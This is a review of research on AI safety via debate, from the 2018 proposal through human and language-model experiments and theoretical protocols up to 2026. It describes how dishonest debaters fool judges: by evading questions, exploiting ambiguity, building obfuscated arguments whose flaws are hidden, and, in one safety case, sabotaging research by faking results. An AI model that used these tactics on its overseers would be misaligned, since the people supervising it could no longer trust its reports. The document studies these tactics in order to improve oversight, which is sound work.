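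The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong. Like the theorems in *Perceptrons*, it is correct, but little follows from it when its premises fail. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and said that only experiments could show whether debate works with real models and people.

### The image experiment

"AI safety via debate" (2018) reported an experiment with the MNIST handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few random non-blank pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Then two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither could misreport a pixel. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The test was harder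 than a choice between two digits, because the program arguing for a wrong digit won an image if any of the nine wrong digits fooled the judge.

In these games the liar had to name its digit at the start. When it didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong one, the judge's accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Requiring the liar to commit therefore produced about half of the improvement with six pixels and over two-thirds with four.

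The experiment was weak evidence about debate in general. The programs chose each pixel by trying out thousands of continuations against the judge itself, without having learned to debate. Random pixels were also an easy baseline, since a single helper choosing pixels carefully would probably beat them too.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge. In informal games, they found it "extremely difficult to lie". For example, if the honest player says a spot is the cat's green eye and the liar says it is a blade of grass, the honest player can reply that grass would also be green just above or below the spot. Eventually the liar runs out of plausible explanations, and revealing a single pixel settles the dispute.

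### People in place of models

In *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell called for experiments in which people play every part. Their reason, as quoted by the technology site Packt Hub, was that machine learning was "too primitive to do many interesting tasks". To imitate a model that is cleverer than its judge, the experimenter gives the debaters information that the judge lacks.

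Using people in place of AI debaters makes both successes and failures harder to interpret. A person told to lie may do it less well than a model that has practised over millions of games, so debate could work with people but fail with stronger debaters. Debate could also fail with people because an honest expert overlooks a winning argument that a better debater would find.

### OpenAI's physics debates

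Beth Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving ran human debates at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They began with a conventional plan, which they described early the next year in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. Debaters would exchange free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and online workers would judge the transcripts. The team would then compare the workers' accuracy with that of people who had seen nothing, or had seen one explanation that might be right or wrong.

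The online workers who judged the first debates rushed. The team then brought in able, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. The team treated each failure as a fault in the rules and looked for a rule to fix it, though it could easily have written a paper at this point reporting that debate does not help people.

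The researchers also dropped the statistical comparisons. They now wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and everyone involved to feel that the liar was at a fundamental disadvantage. This was much quicker to check, so they could try more rules. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

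The most obvious fault was evasion. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject. When questioned about ice of uneven density, one asked what "the density varying" meant and then posed a new question. Under the new rules, each debater made a few short claims and the other objected to particular ones. The next round dealt with a single disputed claim, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. In the team's toy example, a debater says that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to whether there are five primes up to 10, and then to whether there are two "between 5 and 10".

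That last phrase shows the next fault, ambiguity. If "between" includes 5, there are two such primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice in the total. If it excludes 5, there is only one. A dishonest debater can use whichever meaning defends the claim under attack. In the physics debates, one debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water spills over only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increases, and it does not. It was very difficult to explain this to a judge in 250 characters.

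The solution was *cross-examination*, in which the program saves a copy of each debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy to clarify the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. If its answers are inconsistent, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. This is easy with software, but people can't be copied, so human debaters had to replay the debate when an answer surprised them or bring in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

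*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) described more faults and new rules to address them. Dishonest debaters could make several true claims that together gave a false impression, leaving the opponent with no false claim to attack. The team therefore added a question to every round about which answer the claims supported, and debaters could dispute that as well. When chance decided who chose the next topic, dishonest debaters could also loop, returning to the same pointless question until the debate ran out. To discourage this, the team deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the topic. Honest debaters could regain the points by leading the judge to a real mistake, while dishonest ones would keep losing points without finding one.

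The team also changed the scoring, which had rewarded whichever debater's probability was closer to the actual outcome. Under that rule, if a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the honest debater says 98%, a liar who says 99.99% wins 98 times in 100. The new score was based on the logarithm of the probability each debater gave to the actual outcome. In the same example, the honest debater loses 0.14 bits on average and the liar loses 0.27, because the new score heavily penalizes the liar's rare mistakes.

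### How the work at OpenAI ended

No change of rules stopped a dishonest debater from building an argument so long and tangled that neither side could find the error in it. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. They also doubted that debate could check knowledge that a model has picked up from patterns in data and can't justify step by step. They had begun work on a different approach to such knowledge, and thought it "probably better investigated through ML experiments or theoretical research" than through experiments with people.

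In April 2021 Barnes told Filan (2021), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that she was no longer working on debate and that Christiano was starting a research organisation. So the human debates ended partly because the people running them moved on, and partly because they thought the next step needed other methods. Barnes was pessimistic about debate, but said the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that dishonest debaters could exploit the remaining problem at will. She also described the work as "fiddling around" with rules and thought "experiments" was a slightly strong word for it.

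The team reached this negative verdict carefully. It had tried many versions of debate and named the specific problem that stopped it. But it had tested them mostly on one kind of question, with a small group of people. Its reports that new rules had fixed a fault rest largely on what participants observed, because the team had given up controlled comparisons to move quickly.

Asked in July 2022 what had happened to debate, Irving told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that he was "still doing that stuff" at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He was working on abilities that models would need first, such as supporting an answer with quotations. His team had not yet built the full system, and he thought most of the major uncertainties remained. In the 2018 design, the judge listened in silence until the end, but Irving had come to think that judges need to ask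 questions and say what they currently believe, so that debaters can correct misunderstandings.

### The null results of 2022

Two studies from New York University in 2022 used questions from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. Samuel Bowman, who led the group, wanted to know whether people could answer them reliably without anyone spending the 20 minutes or so it takes to read a story. The group paid people to write the arguments because language models still handled long texts badly and were unlikely to help a judge if skilled writers couldn't.

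In the one-turn study, 14 freelance writers wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for a right or a wrong answer, supported each with one to three short quotations, and earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds per question with the whole story on the screen. They saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. They did best with the quotations but no arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers worked separately, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the other side's case.

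The two-turn study tested this by adding a written rebuttal to each argument. It also used better judges, the best 16 of 32 freelancers in a trial round, and allowed them five minutes per judgement. In the trial, these 16 had typically spent about a minute on the arguments and two on the story, so five minutes was not especially short.

In the condition with simple incentives, judges who saw no arguments answered 74.8% of questions correctly. Those who saw the opening arguments got 72.8%, and after the rebuttals they got 72.2%. Parrish and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. Judges could decline to answer. On the questions they answered, their first judgements were right 78% of the time with arguments and 81% without. When the group changed the incentives so that judges should answer only if they were at least 75% sure, both figures were about 82%.

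These results are good evidence that short written arguments add little for a reader who can also search the story, but much weaker evidence about whether an opponent is useful. The judges in the comparison condition still saw quotations picked by writers on both sides, so they had much of the evidence a debate would have given them. All the arguments were written before the judges arrived, so a confused judge could not ask questions.

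In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) called the first result "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice, and said it should not change most people's views. Christiano replied that he strongly suspected debates with more turns could handle these questions, and that if they could not, it would be significant news about debate or about human reasoning. He was also glad to see an early negative result, since people rarely publish them.

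Barnes was less confident that more turns would be enough. Her own debates about a short story had failed when the question depended on an implied meaning, because the debaters often didn't know what in the text had convinced them. An honest debater in that position has nothing specific to show the judge. But she guessed that the NYU debates had failed because they were too shallow.

After the second null result, Bowman wrote that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, "but not on this task" and not with such limits on time and discussion. The group was starting a "fail-fast" search of other settings, trying many designs briefly and dropping those that showed no promise. Bowman was right to blame the limits on discussion, but he wrote off the task too soon, since the design that eventually worked used the same set of questions.

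### The 2023 study

The group was piloting the new design by the autumn of 2022 and collected its data from February to August 2023. The 19 participants, who included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team and six of the researchers, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted from the story. After the debaters gave simultaneous opening statements, the judge could ask questions, say which points still needed a response and show the debaters how likely each answer seemed. Each debater then had up to 750 characters per round, a third of which could be quotations that the software had checked against the story.

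Judges decided when to stop. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. Someone who declared the answers equally likely at the start would score −1. The logarithm punishes confident mistakes heavily, and the second term discourages judges from dragging out the debate until they have seen most of the story. After each debate, everyone learned the right answer, so judges could adjust their approach over the months. (The online workers of 2022 had also learned after each question whether they were right.)

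Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed. The adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, and the judge knows which answer the adviser is defending but not whether it is right. Advisers could write twice as much per round as a debater, so judges got the same amount of text either way. The group meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a person must rate answers from an expert who may be misleading them. Models trained with RLHF are often right much more than half the time, so beating consultancy does not show that debate beats RLHF as companies use it.

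Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story, compared with 4.0 rounds and 5.8% for consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges' scores averaged −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy, where they would have scored higher by declaring the answers equally likely and stopping immediately.

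The difference in accuracy has a p-value of 0.04, so a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two formats were equally good. One more wrong judgement among the debates would have pushed the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison was also not fully controlled. The group added consultancy only in June 2023, after months of debates, and the mix of participants changed over time. By then the judges were more experienced, which should have helped consultancy, but the advisers may also have become better at deceiving them. Some participants were researchers on the project, and everyone could tell which format they were in.

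Judges made about two dozen mistakes each in debate and consultancy. In half of the consultancy mistakes, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, which is a problem that an opponent should solve. In a third of the debate mistakes, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody could answer the judge's final reasoning. If another round had corrected all of these, debate accuracy would have been about 90%. In nearly half of the debate mistakes, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. The two best judges made no mistakes in 36 debates.

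### What changed between 2022 and 2023

| | One turn, 2022 | Two turns, 2022 | Longer debates, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 14 freelance writers | Freelance writers | 19 people, including 12 from a university debate team |
| Exchange | One argument per side | One argument and one rebuttal per side | 2.7 rounds on average, with questions from the judge |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | The same 19 people, in turns |
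| Time | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per judgement | No fixed limit, but a small penalty for each extra round |
| Access to the story | All of it, within the time limit | All of it, within the time limit | Only the debaters' quotations |
| Comparison | Story and quotations without arguments | Story and quotations without arguments | One adviser, wrong half of the time |
| Accuracy with debate | No clear gain | 72.2%, against 74.8% without | 84%, against 74% without an opponent |

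The 72% and 84% in the last row measure different things, so they don't show that debate improved. The 2022 experiment tested whether arguments help judges who can look for the answer in the story themselves. In 2023, the judges couldn't read the story and depended entirely on people who might be lying, so the experiment tested whether adding an opponent would help. Arguments could easily be useless to judges who have the story even if an opponent is valuable to those who don't. The 2023 setup is closer to the situation debate is meant for, since a person supervising a very capable model may have no practical way to check the evidence alone.

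The 2023 study still counts as a revival because it kept the opponent, the part that debate's proponents expected to matter. It doesn't show which of its changes led to the better result. Length alone probably doesn't explain it, since an average of 2.7 rounds is not much more than two turns. Skilled debaters and judges who could ask questions are more plausible explanations, but the study changed both at once, along with nearly everything else.

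How well debate did also depends on the standard. OpenAI's team had wanted more than 90%, and by that standard 84% is a failure. Hardly any format could have passed, though, because some of the questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%. Irving later argued that a high standard of reliability distinguished Barnes's experiments from some later ones. A small but significant gain over a weak baseline can justify more work on a method, but a supervisor who relies on debate needs to know how often it gives the wrong answer.

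Judges in the 2023 study saw quotations from both sides in debate but from only one side in consultancy, so the study also can't show how much of the benefit came from the opponent's arguments and how much from the opponent's evidence. The 2022 studies separated the two by showing judges the quotations with and without the arguments, but those judges could also read the story. Adding a third group of judges, who couldn't read the story and saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, would show how much of the ten-point gain came from the arguments.

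## The obfuscated-arguments problem and the proposed answers

The null results of 2022 came from short trials of simple formats, whereas OpenAI's team had spent more than a year changing the rules before it found the obstacle that stopped it in 2020, the *obfuscated argument*. This is a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, but can only reply that each step has a small chance of being the bad one. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, so the reply doesn't help the judge.

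### How to hide a flaw

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number and the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose the debate is about whether the number has any factors. The honest debater runs a test for primes and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which could thereby factor the number. So the honest debater guesses, and the dishonest one splits the next range in the same way.

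Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof. They were more worried about a strategy that works on ordinary questions. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends both statements in the same way.

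The recipe is easiest to follow in logic. Let F be the false statement to defend, and let A be a statement with a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater claims

A

A → F

If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is. To defend A, the debater picks another even-chance statement, B, and claims

B → A

(B → A) → A

If A is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on B. Treating A → F the same way gives four claims. Exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

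If one step of an N-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks k steps at random has a k/N chance of finding the error. Ten checks of a 1,000-step argument would find it 1% of the time. Finding no error in ten checks is almost no evidence that the argument is sound, since it would happen 99% of the time with this argument and every time with a sound one. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, ten checks would find an error about 65% of the time. A long argument is therefore dangerous mainly when a single error can invalidate it.

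The OpenAI team could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions it was studying. Its honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two already had about 30 steps each when less than half of the argument was written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. However, when a reader asked whether other experts had also failed to find the hidden flaws, Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically.

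### What the problem did to the theory

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and covers problems in the class PSPACE. Cross-examination extended it to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions have proofs of exponential length. The judge's work still grows only polynomially, as a fixed power of the question's length. For a question 100 symbols long, quadratic growth gives 100², or 10,000, while exponential growth gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Researchers hoped that a person could supervise an argument far too large for anyone to read, as long as each step made sense.

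Real debaters would have limited computing power, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a model's compact concepts would let it navigate a huge argument and unpack only the disputed parts. Obfuscated arguments undermined this hope, because a dishonest debater can build an argument that the honest model's concepts don't fit. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. These have proofs of polynomial length that a checker with access to random numbers can verify in polynomial time.

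This loses a lot, because an expert may be rightly 90% sure of something from years of experience but be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments first and then quote from each other's. Barnes agreed that this would work and said it was close to how debate would probably run in practice, but it would not get beyond the complexity class MA.

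### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved theorems about a protocol much like the one that reader had suggested. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. Alice, who is defending an answer, writes out every step of the reasoning.
2. Bob reads all of it and points to one step as a mistake.
3. The judge checks only that step.

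The honest side can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. Obfuscation fails because Bob can check every step. The factoring trick also fails because Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor, and there are too many to list.

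People often disagree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its methods. Alice has to say how likely a person is to agree that the study has this flaw, for example 75%. If Bob objects, human raters judge that one question, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them agree.

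This version assumes that if people's answers at every step shift by at most δ, the probability of the final conclusion shifts by less than Kδ, for some modest number K. In an argument of 1,000 steps, K could be as high as about 1,000, and then a shift of a tenth of a percentage point at each step could reverse the conclusion. The number of human answers needed grows with K², and it can be large even when K is small. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million answers for one disputed step. Constants in such proofs are usually far from the best possible, but a number of answers that "does not grow" can still be too large to collect.

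The protocol also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict human judgement at every step. Its main drawback is that it loses debate's original appeal, which was that nobody would have to write out the whole argument.

### Making the liar find the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to debates that follow one branch of a large argument, but changed who has to find the mistake. Alice is now the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*:

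1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. Alice picks the subclaim where Bob seems most wrong, and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim, and so on, until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

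Alice earns points by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors. The human judgement reveals the error in the last round. In earlier rounds, the program checks whether Bob's probabilities for the subclaims fit the probability he gave to the claim they support. Later rounds are worth more, so an honest Alice who loses points early can win them back when a human judgement tests Bob's answer in the last round.

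Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice splits that subclaim the same way, Bob's error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore earns almost nothing unless she finds a flaw, whereas in the older game Bob lost if he couldn't find it.

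But a dishonest Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one, Bob can again give each a probability of 90%, be only slightly wrong about each, and still reject the conclusion. The protocol therefore needs *stability*, which means that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities can change the conclusion's probability only slightly.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains stability with an argument that rests on a majority of published studies. If Alice says 66 of 99 studies support a claim, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong for the majority to disappear. In the table, ρ measures an argument's sensitivity and equals one divided by the chance that a single random check finds an error when the conclusion is false and Alice has hidden as few errors as possible.

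| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Chance that one check finds an error | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies agree, majority needed | 17 | 26% | about 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree, majority needed | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 1,000 steps, all of which must hold | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

When a debate has several rounds of splitting, these chances multiply. Three rounds of the first kind of argument would catch a false claim in at least about one of every 64 debates, even though the full argument has nearly a million parts at its lowest level.

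Besides stability, the guarantee assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim that might come up. It holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's computing needs grow exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The proof that a good enough Bob exists relies on a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the right answers, so training would have to find such a Bob some other way. The paper's original main theorem also contained an error, acknowledged in a corrected version of July 2026, that came from the way the paper had defined stability.

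If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may fail to get a true answer accepted, but a false answer still doesn't win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. The exception is when a fragile argument is made stable by voting over many pieces of evidence for each claim, as they suggest, which is safe only if those pieces are independent. Twenty studies that share one faulty dataset would pass the vote, and the protocol can't detect the shared error.

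### How much of the obstacle is real

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that the argument is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and is more likely to pick those that matter more. The guarantee now holds for every question, and each player does best by being honest whatever the other does.

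They also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can consult but not look inside. For the argument with 1,000 steps that must all hold, Bob and the judge together have to consult human judgement, or Bob's knowledge of it, at least 900 times to be right 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano had guessed nearly the same in 2020, when they wrote that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for us to find a single flaw or robust enough to survive a few.

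Like the theorems in *Perceptrons*, this one depends on its premises. It allows the error to be anywhere in an argument, whereas a physicist has some idea where arguments about icebergs tend to go wrong. Li and colleagues say that further progress will require relaxing the black-box assumption, though they doubt anyone could read human judgement like a program's code.

The opponent may matter less if arguments have to be robust anyway. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. They built protocols in which a single untrusted prover convinces a checker who examines only a few human judgements. Some of these protocols require the result to stay the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong, a condition close to stability. They also require the whole computation to be specified in advance, whereas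 debaters can decide how to break down an argument as they go. The opponent therefore still adds something, but much of the protection in both approaches comes from redundancy in the argument.

### Whether real arguments are stable

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, showed how much could depend on this. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs, from the UK AI Security Institute, is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent spends about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does work that would take a person one to two weeks, and sends back a report.

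The case rests on four claims: that training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in debate, that an agent playing this well is honest except in a small share of cases, that continued training keeps that share small during use, and that a few errors in this setting can't cause a disaster. The second claim fails if obfuscated arguments win debates. Buhl and colleagues relied on prover–estimator debate, then unpublished, to prevent that. They noted that the protocol gives no answer when stability fails and would not be very useful if this happened often. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind.

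How often it would happen depends on the subject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that conclusions from many noisy experiments may be stable while mathematical proofs are not, and that debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. AI research includes both kinds of claim. A claim that a training method works can rest on dozens of runs, but a claim that a program contains no sabotage fails if one line is bad. Legal contracts, the leading example in the 2023 paper, look even less stable, since the paper mentions misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions.

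Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, reported what they call the first full test of prover–estimator debate with trained language models. They used Llama models with one, three and eight billion weights, on the same reading questions as the New York University studies. The models learned almost nothing in roughly 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate from the three-billion-weight model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% every time.

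Guan and Hou say that this does not refute the protocol, but they also call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale". Their experiment can't support the second claim, because the models were small even for 2026, the debates were shallow, and training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days on their hardware. An experiment can't test a theory about honest and dishonest ways of breaking a question into parts if its provers can't find relevant parts. They also didn't measure obfuscation, so their results don't show whether models trained to debate would learn to hide flaws.

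### What the obstacle justified in 2020

To justify giving up on debate in 2020, the OpenAI team would have needed evidence that most useful arguments are fragile, or that no change of rules could help. It had only arguments it had constructed itself about one kind of question, and it had not systematically tested them on other experts.

Barnes and Christiano made a narrower claim that the evidence did justify. They wrote that the problem might be "an important quantitative limitation" and that debate might still check arguments too large for an unaided person, if those arguments were small compared with the computation used in training. This negative verdict was sound, and the 2026 lower bound supports it. They went further and said that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. That may well be right, but it was a judgement about the world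 that debates about icebergs could not settle.

It was also reasonable to switch from human debates to proofs. A proof could show whether other rules would prevent obfuscation, while more debates would only have produced more examples of it. Barnes and Christiano had described the failure precisely enough for others to prove theorems about it, whereas Widrow's group in the 1960s knew only that its procedures failed to train two layers. The 2023 paper listed the problem as open, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the 2025 protocol to deal with it. The protocol is still a form of debate because it keeps an opponent who gains by doubting false claims, but it will count as a revival only when models can learn to play it.

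## Debate between language models, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has yet trained language models to play prover–estimator debate well, so the evidence about AI debaters comes from shorter and simpler games. Researchers have used these games in two ways that are easy to confuse.

In debate *at answer time*, two models with fixed weights argue, a judge reads their arguments, and researchers count how often the judge is right. In *debate training*, reinforcement learning uses the judge's verdicts as rewards, so the debaters learn to win more often. Training succeeds if the trained model's own answers are right more often, because users would normally get the answer without a debate. Good results at answer time don't guarantee good results in training, because a judge that copes well with a model's ordinary arguments may still fail against arguments that training has selected for fooling it. Training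 may also work even when debate helps little at answer time, since a critic that adds little to any single verdict may still stop the other model from learning to cheat.

### Debates about hidden stories

When Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4 in 2023, human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The transcripts suggest that the debaters were at fault rather than the format. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also unconvincing when it defended a wrong answer, which left an opponent little to add. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

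Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had met a similar problem. In an update from autumn 2023, its researcher Ansh Radhakrishnan wrote that earlier attempts had failed because the models didn't engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. In the new experiment, each debater, a version of Claude 2, therefore wrote only an opening argument, without seeing the other's. The team trained the debaters to win while training the judge on the correct answers. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw only the questions stayed at about 67%. However, accuracy did not clearly rise with the strength of the debaters, as it would need to for debate to work on more capable models.

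Within months, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a clearer success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used the same story questions with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. The debater wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one. The judges could not read the story.

| | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
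| Model as judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person as judge | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Michael and colleagues may therefore have been right to suspect that GPT-4's instructions were a problem. Khan and colleagues tuned the debaters' instructions to win, used a better model, selected the best arguments and kept only unambiguous questions. Any of these changes could explain the different result, and the study doesn't show which one does.

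They also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants did. The comparison somewhat favored debate, because the model judge in consultancy had believed the consultant about 90% of the time, as Julian Michael pointed out in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Michael therefore trained a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), and trained the debaters by having copies of a Llama model argue against each other. Debate was still the only format in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

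The judges in all of these experiments, like those in the human debates of 2023, did not have the story, so debate may have helped mainly by giving them quotations from it.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, code and science questions in which nothing was hidden from the judge. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when a text was hidden from the judge. On the other tasks the benefit was small or absent, and changing the number of turns made little difference.

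The team noted that companies train models to answer questions rather than to judge debates, which may have favoured the baseline, and that it had not tested debate as a training method. One result was encouraging for such training. When a consultant could choose which answer to defend, the judge believed it as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. In debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice.

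*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation of why debate helps in some cases and not in others. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it and gives reasons. After two rounds of argument, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the proposer also defends its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule that transforms coloured grids. In a companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team reported dropping several datasets because their answer labels were often wrong, and finding others too easy for current models. A null result on either kind of dataset would have been weak evidence against debate.

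Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*, the average of one score for recognising correct solutions and another for recognising wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 41%. The last two columns of the table show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
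|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with simpler instructions) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. The judge also checked the critic's objections, for instance by running a counterexample through the program. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the speakers had said. In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this can't explain why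 only three benefited.

It makes sense that a judge can't learn much from a critic that knows no more than it does. But the two conditions failed together in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. Elasky and colleagues derived the rule from the five pairings it explains, and they describe it as a hypothesis. The successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability might account for both conditions.

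Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the successful pairings. Adding a critic reduced the judge's approval of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving a wrong solution is the more important mistake to prevent if the verdicts will be used as rewards.

However, in the successful pairings the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, so anyone who trusted the critic could have asked it directly. A judge is useful when the critic might lie, but this critic had no reason to, because it was free to agree and gained nothing by winning. The experiment therefore tested something closer to a second opinion than to the debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed.

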